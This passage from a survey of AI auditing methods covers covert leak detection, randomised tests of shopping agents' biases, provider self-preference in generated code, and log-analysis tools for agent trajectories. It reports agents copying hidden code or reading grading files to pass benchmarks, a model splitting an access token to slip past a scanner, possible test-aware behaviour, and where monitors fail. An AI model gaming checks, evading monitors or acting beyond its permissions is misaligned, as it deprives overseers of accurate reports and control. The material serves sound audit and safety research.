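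The monitor first needs calibration data from a period when the owner knows the server is honest. The researchers used 125 honest responses to choose the seven gaps and another 125 to estimate how often each kind of mismatch normally occurs. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 1%, the monitor uses a cautious upper limit for each rate. Even if a kind of mismatch never appears in 125 responses, this limit is about 5.6%, so the bet on that mismatch won't detect an attack that causes it less often. More calibration data would lower the limit. If the server were already leaking during calibration, the leak would become part of the baseline. The owner may also have to recalibrate after a change in the software or the kinds of prompts.

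| Model | Honest responses with a mismatch | Attacker without the seed: median responses before alarm | Attacker with the seed, highest leak rate tested: streams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

Each result comes from 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses, resampled from recorded responses. The monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed and raised no false alarms. An earlier rule that evaluated tokens one by one missed all of these attacks and flagged every honest stream.

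An attacker who knows the seed can change tokens only in near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The last two models in the table had more honest mismatches at wide gaps, which made the attack harder to distinguish from normal operation. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token without detection. Leaking a 256-bit password or key at that rate takes about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 responses of the average length in the experiment. Copying billions of weights would take far longer, so the monitor is more useful against weight theft than against the theft of a small secret.

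### Agents whose actions change what they see next

The seed check should work fairly well for agents, because it takes the preceding text as given. The auditor can feed the reference model the agent's actual history, including the results of its tool calls, and check each new token. If the agent always chooses as the reference would, it will reach the same situations, as long as the environment responds the same way. But small departures that the auditor tolerates can add up over a run, as with the exclusive contract.

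Rerunning whole tasks is much noisier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature zero. After 93 identical tokens, one run continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code. They made different tool calls and got different results, and only one solved the task. An auditor who compared the two logs position by position, as the MMD test does, would see two very different agents.

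*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured this divergence by replaying recorded runs up to a given step and then letting either the same model or a different one continue. It scored the difference in later actions on a scale where 0 means identical. Averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 for the same model and from 0.58 to 0.95 for a different one. Under matching conditions, the different model always diverged more than the same model. But because the ranges overlap, no single threshold would work for every kind of task.

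The auditor also has to decide which part of an action to compare. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent uses from the details it passes to them, and predicts that agents vary more in the details. A test that compared only the sequence of tools would miss the purchasing agent's tilt, because the agent uses the same ordering tool whichever supplier it picks.

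The sample sizes from the text experiments don't apply here either. An auditor can detect that a provider is using 4-bit weights from three hundred tokens because that change slightly affects nearly every token the model might write. A preference for C affects only the few tokens that name a supplier, so a single order gives little evidence, however much the agent writes about it. If the company has deliberately replaced the model with a better one, the text will differ everywhere, and the auditor has to compare how often each model picks C.

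Recreating individual decisions is probably the most useful part of this work for auditing agents. When *The Replay Gap* repeated 11,702 recorded actions in a fresh environment, only one returned a different status code from the original. An auditor could rebuild the moment before each purchase in the same way and have both models choose a supplier several times. *AgentAssay* (2026) puts the cost of one agent trial at 1 cent to $1, so 670 trials would cost about $7 to $670. Real purchases are hard to undo, so the company would have to run these trials on a copy of its ordering system.

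## Experiments that randomise the options an agent sees

An auditor with a copy of the ordering system can change the offers the agent sees in it. Suppose the auditor randomly assigns the names A, B and C to three offers before each trial. An agent that ignores names has a one-in-three chance of picking the offer called C, however it weighs price against delivery time. This baseline comes from the auditor's shuffling, so the audit doesn't need a trusted policy.

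The auditor can then count C's orders as before, and again needs 670 trials, each started afresh, to detect the purchasing agent's tilt. A change in the mix of products can't cause extra false alarms, because the shuffling doesn't depend on the product.

The same method works for position, price, ratings and badges. If the auditor assigns a badge at random, the options with it are on average no better than those without it, so any difference beyond chance in how often the agent picks them is an effect of the badge. Such an experiment can show which features affect the agent's choices, but not whether they should. For example, an agent may favour the name C because it has information that C delivers on time.

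Some trials have a right answer. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed shopping agents eight listings that were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one 64% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### From a coefficient to a probability

When several attributes vary at once, the auditor needs a statistical model to separate their effects. The standard choice is the *conditional logit*. Each option j has a score V_j, the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a coefficient β. The model assumes that the agent adds random noise to every score and picks the option with the highest total. If the noise is independent for each option and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of picking option j is

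P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k)

where the sum runs over all the options. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) credits this form to Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974. To fit the model, the auditor looks for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

Raising an attribute by Δ multiplies the option's odds by exp(βΔ). An option that the agent picked with probability p will then have the probability

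p′ = p × exp(βΔ) / (1 − p + p × exp(βΔ))

Allouah and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 1.06 for the effect of an "Overall Pick" badge on Claude Sonnet 4's choices. The badge therefore multiplies a product's odds of being picked by exp(1.06), or 2.89. A product that the agent picks 10% of the time without the badge has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The badge raises those odds to 0.321, a probability of 24.3%.

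The purchasing agent's tilt raises C's odds from 0.5 to 0.667, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.29. The auditor can also express the tilt as a price difference. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the logarithm of price was −1.62. If the purchasing agent responded to price in the same way, C could charge about 19% more (a factor of exp(0.29/1.62)) and still get a third of the orders.

The conditional logit formula implies that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options available, which is often wrong. If supplier B opened a second shop with identical offers, the new shop would probably take most of its orders from B. The formula predicts that it would take orders from A, B and C in proportion to their shares.

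### What moves shopping agents

Allouah and colleagues built a mock online store that shows eight products in two rows of four. They used real listings from eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines, and generated 500 scenarios for each category. In every scenario they shuffled the products' positions, assigned badges at random, and changed each product's price, rating and number of reviews by random amounts. They prompted the agent to choose a good product for a typical person. The analysis included between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each model.

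The first two rows of the table show what the fitted coefficients imply for eight identical products. If position didn't matter, the agent would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The other rows start from a product that the agent picks 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | 27% (top row, second column) | 37% (top row, first column) | 20% (top row, third column) |
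| Worst position | 3% (bottom row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 was choosing, moving a product from the bottom row to the top helped its seller about as much as halving the price. Instructing the models to ignore position made no significant difference for either of them, and for Gemini it weakened the effect but did not remove it.

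In 1,000 separate runs per category, the researchers changed only the products' positions and measured each product's share of the choices. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no orders. Shuffling rules out position as the cause of these differences, but the products differ in price, rating and brand, so the shares alone don't show which of these attributes the models weighed differently.

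Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while the researchers were writing their paper. With the preview, moving a product to the top row lowered its odds of being chosen by 7% (a coefficient of −0.07). With the official release, the same move raised them by 80% (a coefficient of 0.59). The most popular office lamp and the most popular toilet paper both changed, although the listings were the same. A company whose ordering page always listed C in the same place could see C's share jump after such an update without anyone having favoured C.

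Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, point out that randomising the order of the options removes the advantage of being listed early. A purchasing company can do this for every real order with almost no extra work. Position would then add random noise to the log but would not systematically favour any option.

### Seventeen models and thirty people

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. In each trial, an agent browsed two product pages from the same category and added one product to its cart. The researchers combined 50 pairs of products with ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and showed each message on the first page, the second page or neither, for a total of 1,500 combinations. Thirty people made 50 choices each, so the human baseline covers the same 1,500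 trials.

| Feature of the product | Largest increase in any model's choices | Increase for people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 88.8 points (GPT-4.1 Nano) | 4.0 |
| Higher rating | 81.2 points (o4-mini) | 5.0 |
| Lower price | 34.3 points (GPT-4o Mini) | 9.4 |
| Persuasive message | 37.2 points (Claude Sonnet 4) | 9.9 |

Picking the most extreme of 17 models exaggerates the contrast, and only the messages had a statistically significant effect on people. Still, averaged over the four features, every model was more sensitive than the people. The models' averages ranged from about 13 to 31 points, compared with about 7 for the people.

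The models reacted much more strongly when the researchers removed other differences between the products. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick became 93.2 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product. When prices were equal too, a message made GPT-4o 62.1 points more likely to choose a product. People didn't take part in these versions, so their 9.4 and 9.9 points can't be fairly compared with these two figures.

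The original pairs used the products' own prices, so a cheaper product might also have differed in other ways that attracted the agents. To test this, the researchers ran an equal-price version, in which they overwrote the prices the agents saw so that both products in a pair cost the same. The products that had been cheaper lost their advantage in nearly every model, which suggests the agents had been responding to the price itself.

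Cherep and colleagues also found that small differences in price or rating were often enough to change an agent's choice and that larger ones added little. For such an agent, a conditional logit that multiplies the price difference by one coefficient would underestimate the effect of a small discount and overestimate the effect of a large one.

A choice rate can also be too close to 100% to show which of two cues has the stronger effect. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered GPT-4o pairs of matched products and added a sentence to one of them. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the added sentence almost every time, whether the sentence was a neutral fact or a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product. The researchers then raised that product's price until GPT-4o picked it only half the time. This took a 2% increase with the neutral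 sentence and about 13% with the sales claim.

An overall rate of 50% is just as ambiguous. The small model Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option in about 97% of trials. Because each product came first equally often, the model looked indifferent between the products when it was hardly comparing them. An auditor should therefore report results for each position before averaging them.

The study ran 113,472 trials, but each condition used only six pairs of products. The price that offset the sales claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs. Buecheler and colleagues warn that repeated trials on the same pair are not independent evidence about products in general. Choices from a single session have the same problem, and the remedy here is to add products.

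### Cloud services in generated code

A tilt is more worrying if it benefits someone who could have caused it. Several companies that develop language models also sell cloud services, and programmers often let a model decide which service their code will use.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models to write programs for 30 kinds of task that rely on an outside service, such as speech recognition or sending email. They identified the providers in 20,026 responses and measured how unevenly each model spread its choices. Their measure was the *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income. With n providers sorted from the least to the most used, and x_i the number of times the model used provider i,

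Gini index = Σ (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ x_i)

The index is 0 when all providers get equal shares. For the purchasing log of 90, 90 and 120 orders, it is (−2×90 + 0×90 + 2×120)/(3×300), or 0.067. The maximum for n providers is (n−1)/n, so the index would be 0.67 if C got all 300 orders. The median over all models and tasks was 0.80, the value when one of five providers gets everything. In speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's responses used Google's services.

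The index measures concentration, so it would be the same if every response had used one other company's service instead of Google's. It also uses an even split as its baseline, though the services may not be equally good. DeepSeek has no obvious reason to promote Google, so its concentration on Google's services seems to reflect their popularity more than favouritism. Among 15 tasks that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support, Google's model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, preferred Google in eight, while most other models tended to choose Amazon.

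Zhang and colleagues checked whether popularity could explain the pattern. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, but more than 30% of the responses for cloud hosting used Amazon's services and only 2% used Microsoft's. Market share is a poor proxy for how often each provider appears in the training data, because customers of one provider may publish far more code than those of another. The researchers had no access to the training data.

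They also gave the models existing code to debug, translate or extend. In 2% of 571,057 responses, the model replaced the service in the user's code with another provider's without being asked. In a small user study, 87% of participants didn't notice the replacement and accepted the code.

### Comparing a developer's models with other models

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark designed to separate popularity from favouritism. It has 20 kinds of programming task for which several providers offer comparable services. The researchers tested ten models tied to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and three with no such ties, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. For each task, they subtracted the rate at which the three unaffiliated models chose a provider from the rate at which that provider's own model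 did.

If every model uses Google for speech recognition, the difference is zero. Over 15,600 single requests, six of the ten affiliated models significantly favoured their own provider. The researchers then had seven of these models and the three unaffiliated ones work as agents that each wrote a ten-file project.

| Model (provider) | Excess over unaffiliated models, single requests | Excess when working as an agent |
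|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI/Microsoft) | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

All seven models favoured their own provider when they worked as agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 16.3 points, although on single requests it had chosen Google less often than the unaffiliated models did.

Models also tended to keep using services from the company they chose first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's services accounted for 90.3% of its choices in later files that did unrelated jobs. This doesn't prove that the first choice caused the later ones, because the figure would also be high if the model favoured Google in every file. The corresponding figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus and Alibaba was 77.8%, but it comes from only about nine projects because the model rarely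 chose Alibaba in the first file.

Subtracting the unaffiliated models' choices removes the effect of popularity that influences all models equally, but not the effect of differences in training data between developers. For example, Google may have trained Gemini on more of its own documentation simply because it was easily available. Blankenstein and colleagues showed that exposure alone can shift a model's choices. After they further trained a small model on text full of references to one of several equivalent online tools, it chose that tool's provider more often.

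Lack of knowledge can explain only part of the excess. The prompt listed each provider's alternatives in half of the agent runs. Nova Pro's excess was 10.6 points with the list and 51.0 without it, so it may often have failed to consider Amazon's rivals when they were not listed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess was larger with the list, at 19.6 points compared with 13.1. Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent.

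### Holding the training data fixed

An experimenter can rule out familiarity as the cause of a model's preference by changing only the identity its instructions give it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match company names with positive and negative words. When the instructions described it as ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers. When they described it as Google's Gemini, it favoured OpenAI in only 10%. The training data were identical in both cases, so they can't explain the change.

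The effects on decisions were much smaller. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. When answering as ChatGPT, it gave 5.74 to a version that used GPT and 5.62 to one that used Gemini. When answering as Gemini, it gave them 5.60 and 5.88 respectively.

Another approach is to change only a label. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Differences in quality can't explain this. An honest belief that one model is better could explain it, but the two agents would then have to hold opposite beliefs, each favouring its own developer.

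Betley and colleagues also asked models to break ties by choosing at random between two leisure activities for a user. Several models more often chose the activities they had said they preferred, and mostly presented the choice as random. They stayed biased even with access to a clock they could have used to randomise. A company that wants random choices among acceptable suppliers therefore shouldn't rely on asking the agent to make them.

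A model may also seem to favour its own writing because all models share a preference for machine-written text. Earlier researchers had five models write product descriptions and then choose between these and descriptions by people, and the models usually chose the machine-written ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compares all 25 pairings of writer and chooser and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. Supplier C might therefore gain orders by having any popular model write its product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4.1 rewrite one seller's listing in each category. About three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points.

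### From the test to real orders

Randomisation can establish what caused a choice in the test, but the same agent may choose differently elsewhere. Lehr and colleagues first tested GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website, where it strongly favoured its own name over its rivals'. The preference vanished when they used OpenAI's programming interface, which didn't tell the model who it was. An auditor who tested only through that interface would have missed the preference in the version most people use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, tested both kinds of access and recommend that audits of shopping advice include the conditions consumers face.

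These effects also depend on the user's instructions. In the study by Cherep and colleagues, telling the agent that the user didn't trust experts nearly eliminated the effect of expert recommendations. A coefficient estimated with a generic prompt may therefore poorly predict how an agent will choose when it follows a company's detailed purchasing rules.

An agent might also recognise the test, for example because familiar products have random prices. If it had a hidden preference for C, it could then choose evenly until the test ended. According to Betley and colleagues, Anthropic has reported some lapses in honesty in recent Claude models that were connected with the models' awareness of evaluation.

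The company can reduce this risk by randomising real orders. It could replace the suppliers' names with meaningless codes in a randomly chosen half of the orders and compare C's share in the two halves. An agent that favours the name C can do so only in the orders that show the name. Those are ordinary orders, so the agent can hide its preference only by not acting on it. By the two-sample formula, detecting a rise from a third to 40% takes about 1,360 orders in each half. The comparison would not detect a preference for anything else that identifies C, such as its product numbers, unless the company hid that as well.

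## Studies of long agent logs

An auditor who shuffles supplier names already knows which choice to count, but most records of agents at work aren't lists of choices. A *trajectory*, the record of one run, mixes the agent's reasoning with the commands it ran and their output, and can be as long as a novel. To find a pattern in thousands of trajectories, the auditor first has to turn the text into events that a computer can count.

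For *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises and counted several kinds of behaviour in the 6,390 trajectories. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents often gave up, declaring the task unsolvable in about 30% of their messages. A pass rate would count all of these as ordinary failures.

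### From text to counts

Suppose the purchasing agent now gets quotes by email, and the auditor wants to know how often it approaches supplier C first. A trusted older model does this for a third of purchases, and the new agent does it for 40%. The auditor has to record what both do, divide the record into units, label each unit and compare the two. An error at any step can change the result.

The record may be incomplete. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote one short piece of code to check seven titles in a database. The trajectory shows a single action, but the code connected to the database 35 times. If the purchasing agent sends its emails through a script, the trajectory may not show which supplier it approached first.

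The next step is to choose the unit. If the new agent takes 20 actions per purchase and the older model takes 10, emails to C make up half as large a share of the new agent's actions, even if both email C equally often per purchase. The auditor should therefore use the purchase as the unit. But some patterns are visible only in the whole trajectory. For example, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, studied agents that refused a task at first and later completed it. A language model that reads whole trajectories can miss such patterns, because language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts.

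Labelling errors are easier to calculate. Let s be the share of true cases that the labeller catches, and f the share of other cases that it labels by mistake. If the true share is p, the labelled share is

sp + f(1−p)

Errors that affect both models equally shrink the measured difference between them to s−f times its true size. With s = 80% and f = 10%, the older model's measured share stays at 33.3%, but the new agent's falls from 40% to 38%. Detecting the difference then takes about 1,360 purchases instead of 670.

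Labelling errors that differ between the models are worse, because they can create a false tilt. Suppose the new agent states its plans more clearly, so the labeller catches 95% of its true cases. If the agent approached C first for only a third of purchases, its labelled share would be 38.3%.

Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search missed clear refusals because models word them differently, especially across generations. Comparing two generations with this search would therefore partly measure differences in their vocabulary.

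### Hodoscope

Labelling works only if the auditor knows what to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that finds candidates for labelling in five steps. It compares groups of trajectories, such as different models' attempts at the same tasks.

1. The tool cuts each trajectory into actions, each consisting of one tool call and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out names, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
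3. Another model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
4. The tool estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. A person opens a few actions in the areas where one group stands out and decides whether anything is wrong.

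For K groups, the difference in the fourth step is

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (1/(K−1)) × Σ f_h(x)

where f_g(x) is the density of group g at point x and the sum runs over the other groups. The map colours positive values red. Zhong and colleagues call this a visual guide and not a statistical test. t-SNE also distorts distances, so the size of a red area doesn't measure how much more often a group does something. A suspicious cluster is therefore only a lead to test on new runs.

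The tool can also rank actions for review. It gives priority to actions that have a high Δ and are far from those already on the list, so the reviewer sees several kinds of behaviour early.

Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on about 63,700 actions from three programming benchmarks. The new discovery was in Commit0, where agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project but left in its version history. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a red cluster of commands that read this history, and the reviewers found that the model was copying the old code.

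After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and its running time nearly quadrupled. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so each of those four models probably failed two more tasks than before, and variation between runs could explain some of these smaller drops.

The other two problems were already known. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The map separated several ways of cheating, such as editing the tests and adding code for special cases. On SWE-bench, the model iQuest-Coder had looked up future fixes in a version history.

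To measure the effort saved, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would open before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour.

| Benchmark | Share of misbehaving actions | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope thus reduced the work by a factor of 6 to 23. But the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, ranking actions by the density of their part of the map worked about as well. The count stops at the first case, so it doesn't measure how much work it would take to find every kind of misbehaviour in the log. Each of the three problems made up at least 1% of the group's actions, and Zhong and colleagues warn that rarer ones may not form a visible cluster.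 If every group exploits a loophole equally often, the comparison doesn't help find it.

The second step would probably hide the purchasing agent's tilt, because a summary that leaves out suppliers' names describes an order to C in the same words as an order to A. The auditor could tell the model to keep the names, but would first have to suspect that the choice of supplier matters.

### A judge that needed a hint

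Zhong and colleagues also showed one of iQuest-Coder's history searches to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it was suspicious. Claude called it a routine step, but recognised the problem immediately when they added a description of the known exploit. This test covered one action and one judge, so it doesn't measure how often judges miss new kinds of misbehaviour. The mistake is understandable because programmers often read version histories, and this search was a problem because the history contained the answer.

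Telling a judge what to look for can also make it miss more cheating. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters to the instructions of judges that reviewed whole trajectories. The AUROC of a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.619 to 0.684. But at a 5% false alarm rate, a much stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, caught 58% of cheating with the examples, down from 86% without them. The examples may have narrowed its search to those tricks.

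### Checking the labels

Once the auditor has a pattern to count, they need to check that the labels are right. Dubois and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and other organisations, describe a procedure that uses Inspect Scout, an open-source library for searching agent logs. They call any automated method for detecting a pattern a *scanner*. The auditor states the purpose of the analysis, organises the logs, reads some of them, narrows the question, builds a scanner, validates it and only then uses the results.

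Their example scanner is a language model that sorts runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They advise making scanners cite the relevant part of the log, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. Early versions of their scanner occasionally continued the hacking task instead of grading it.

The auditor validates the scanner by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of runs. The sample should cover every category and include borderline cases, as well as runs the scanner didn't flag, so that the auditor can find cases it missed. The people labelling the runs shouldn't see the scanner's answers, and the auditor has to repeat the validation after changing the scanner's model.

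In the example, the scanner agreed with a researcher's labels on 99% of 400 runs. Dubois and colleagues then found runs in which the agent had given up and blamed the environment, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and checked the scanner against the validation set again. Fresh runs would have been a better test because the old ones had influenced the new definition.

They leave open how large a validation set should be. The answer depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other runs. In a validation set with 200 runs of each kind, about 99% of its flags are correct. In a log where only 1% of runs contain the behaviour, about half are, and the scanner flags 1.94% of all runs. The auditor can correct for this by solving the earlier formula for the true share:

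p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

This gives 1% again, but only if the auditor knows the false-flag rate f. Two false flags among 200 clean runs are consistent with an f between about 0.1% and 3.6%, so the behaviour's true share could be anything from zero to 1.9%. For a rare behaviour, most of the validation effort should therefore go into clean runs.

### Unrequested steps behind correct results

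*AgentSpy* avoids relying on the agent's own record. It runs the agent on an isolated machine and records every program started, file opened and server contacted, including by the agent's scripts. It then compares repeated runs of a task by the proportions in which they use each resource. For one type of resource, such as files, the similarity of runs a and b is

Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

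where p_a(r) is resource r's share of all uses of that type in run a. The result is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the runs have nothing in common. Three runs of one model on a task about fake citations all passed its nine tests. In their use of commands, the first two runs had a similarity of 0.67, but each had only 0.36 with the third, in which the agent had also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo.

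Bühler and colleagues examined 88 task and model combinations in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers independently read the reports and flagged 16 combinations (18%) for activity unrelated to the task. In eight, the agent contacted services that nobody asked it to use, and in six it read the files used for grading. The two readers disagreed on two of the 88 combinations.

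The 18% is a share of combinations, and a single run was enough to flag a combination, so the share of runs could be anywhere from 6% to 18%. What counts as "unrelated" is also a matter of judgement. The web searches in the citation task counted as unrelated, although the agent was looking up the titles it had been told to check.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 11 of the 16 flags and for all six cases of reading the grading files. But each model had passed a different set of tasks, so these counts don't support a precise comparison between models.

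### What OpenAI reports about its monitoring

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviewed each session of OpenAI's internal coding agents after it ended. A language model read the agent's reasoning and tool use and sent suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported problems that appeared only over a series of actions. During limited internal use, a model built to work for very long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces and reassembled them at runtime, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. OpenAI says each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

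OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can stop a session. When it then replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity but gave no detection rates.

A monitor of this kind still evaluates one trajectory at a time. It could catch a purchasing agent that split one large order into many small ones to avoid a spending limit. But it would not flag the agent that favours C, because that bias appears only across multiple purchases.

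OpenAI has also compared how often different models cause problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes language-model judges that search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse. Conversations with these signs are about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. The judges diagnose what went wrong without a list of known faults, then group similar cases. In one conversation, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, which was annoying only because it was repeated.

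Compared with GPT-4o's problems, GPT-5's more often concerned tone and less often untrue statements. These differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They matched public complaints and release notes, which is reassuring but means that they were not new discoveries. The method depends on users reacting in some way, so it is unlikely to flag a tilt towards C if the company is satisfied with its orders.

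OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* comes closest to an audit against a reference policy. During training, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag a model. It also has different models continue from the same saved conversations, so that a changed workload doesn't affect the comparison. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' responses from a snapshot of the files and the recorded results. An auditor could use the same method to compare C's share between a trusted model and a new one.

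These OpenAI accounts report counts of violations, or differences in the problems that judges find. None reports a test of whether an agent picks each of several acceptable options as often as a trusted policy does.

### A changed habit that looked like a lost ability

A difference in frequency doesn't reveal its cause. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, both models were asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

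However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "not prime" would score zero regardless of its ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, added 500 numbers that were not prime. On the combined questions, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The reply concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed and that the study gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

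A revised version of the study used 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers not prime, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test. The March version can't have been guessing "prime" every time. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must also have correctly identified about 70% of the non-primes.

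The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The reply left out numbers with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the non-primes in the range have one. The March version could apparently spot many of the easy cases, such as even numbers, and guessed "prime" for the hard ones.

The prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the June version usually gave only the answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues dropped that instruction, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, a much smaller gap. Most of the fall seems to come from the June version not writing out its reasoning. Users whose software relied on the old behaviour were worse off either way, but they might have recovered some accuracy with a different prompt.

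Counting answers was enough to prove that GPT-4 had changed, but finding out how it had changed required new questions and a different prompt, which no log of the original answers could have provided.

### Estimating what the search missed

A log search also doesn't show how many problems it missed. The usual remedy is to check a random sample of what it didn't flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer system with several layers of review, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer still gets further review. If that review found three problems in the sample, the best estimate would be about 60 in all the activity that passed.

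Even if reviewers check 1,000 random unflagged runs and find no problem, up to 0.3% of unflagged runs could still contain one, at 95% confidence. In a log of ten million unflagged runs, up to 30,000 could contain a problem.

Even this limit covers only problems the reviewers would recognise. A judge that classifies every search of a version history as routine will pass the exploit in a random sample too, and its estimate of missed cases will be zero. The auditor can test the reviewers by planting known faults in the log, but the result applies only to faults somebody has already thought of.

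## Case records from chess and medicine

Chess officials and health authorities also look for patterns in choices that seem unremarkable one at a time. A good chess move is legal, and the player might have found it without help. A death certificate for an 80-year-old rarely looks suspicious. Unlike most of the AI experiments, these audits have led to action against named people, so the record includes the audits' mistakes as well as their successes.

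### Predicting a player's moves

Chess programs, called engines, play much better than any human, so a player who secretly consults one will tend to play too well for their rating. FIDE, the international chess federation, detects this with a method developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. The method's baseline is a model of how often a player of a given strength would choose each legal move.

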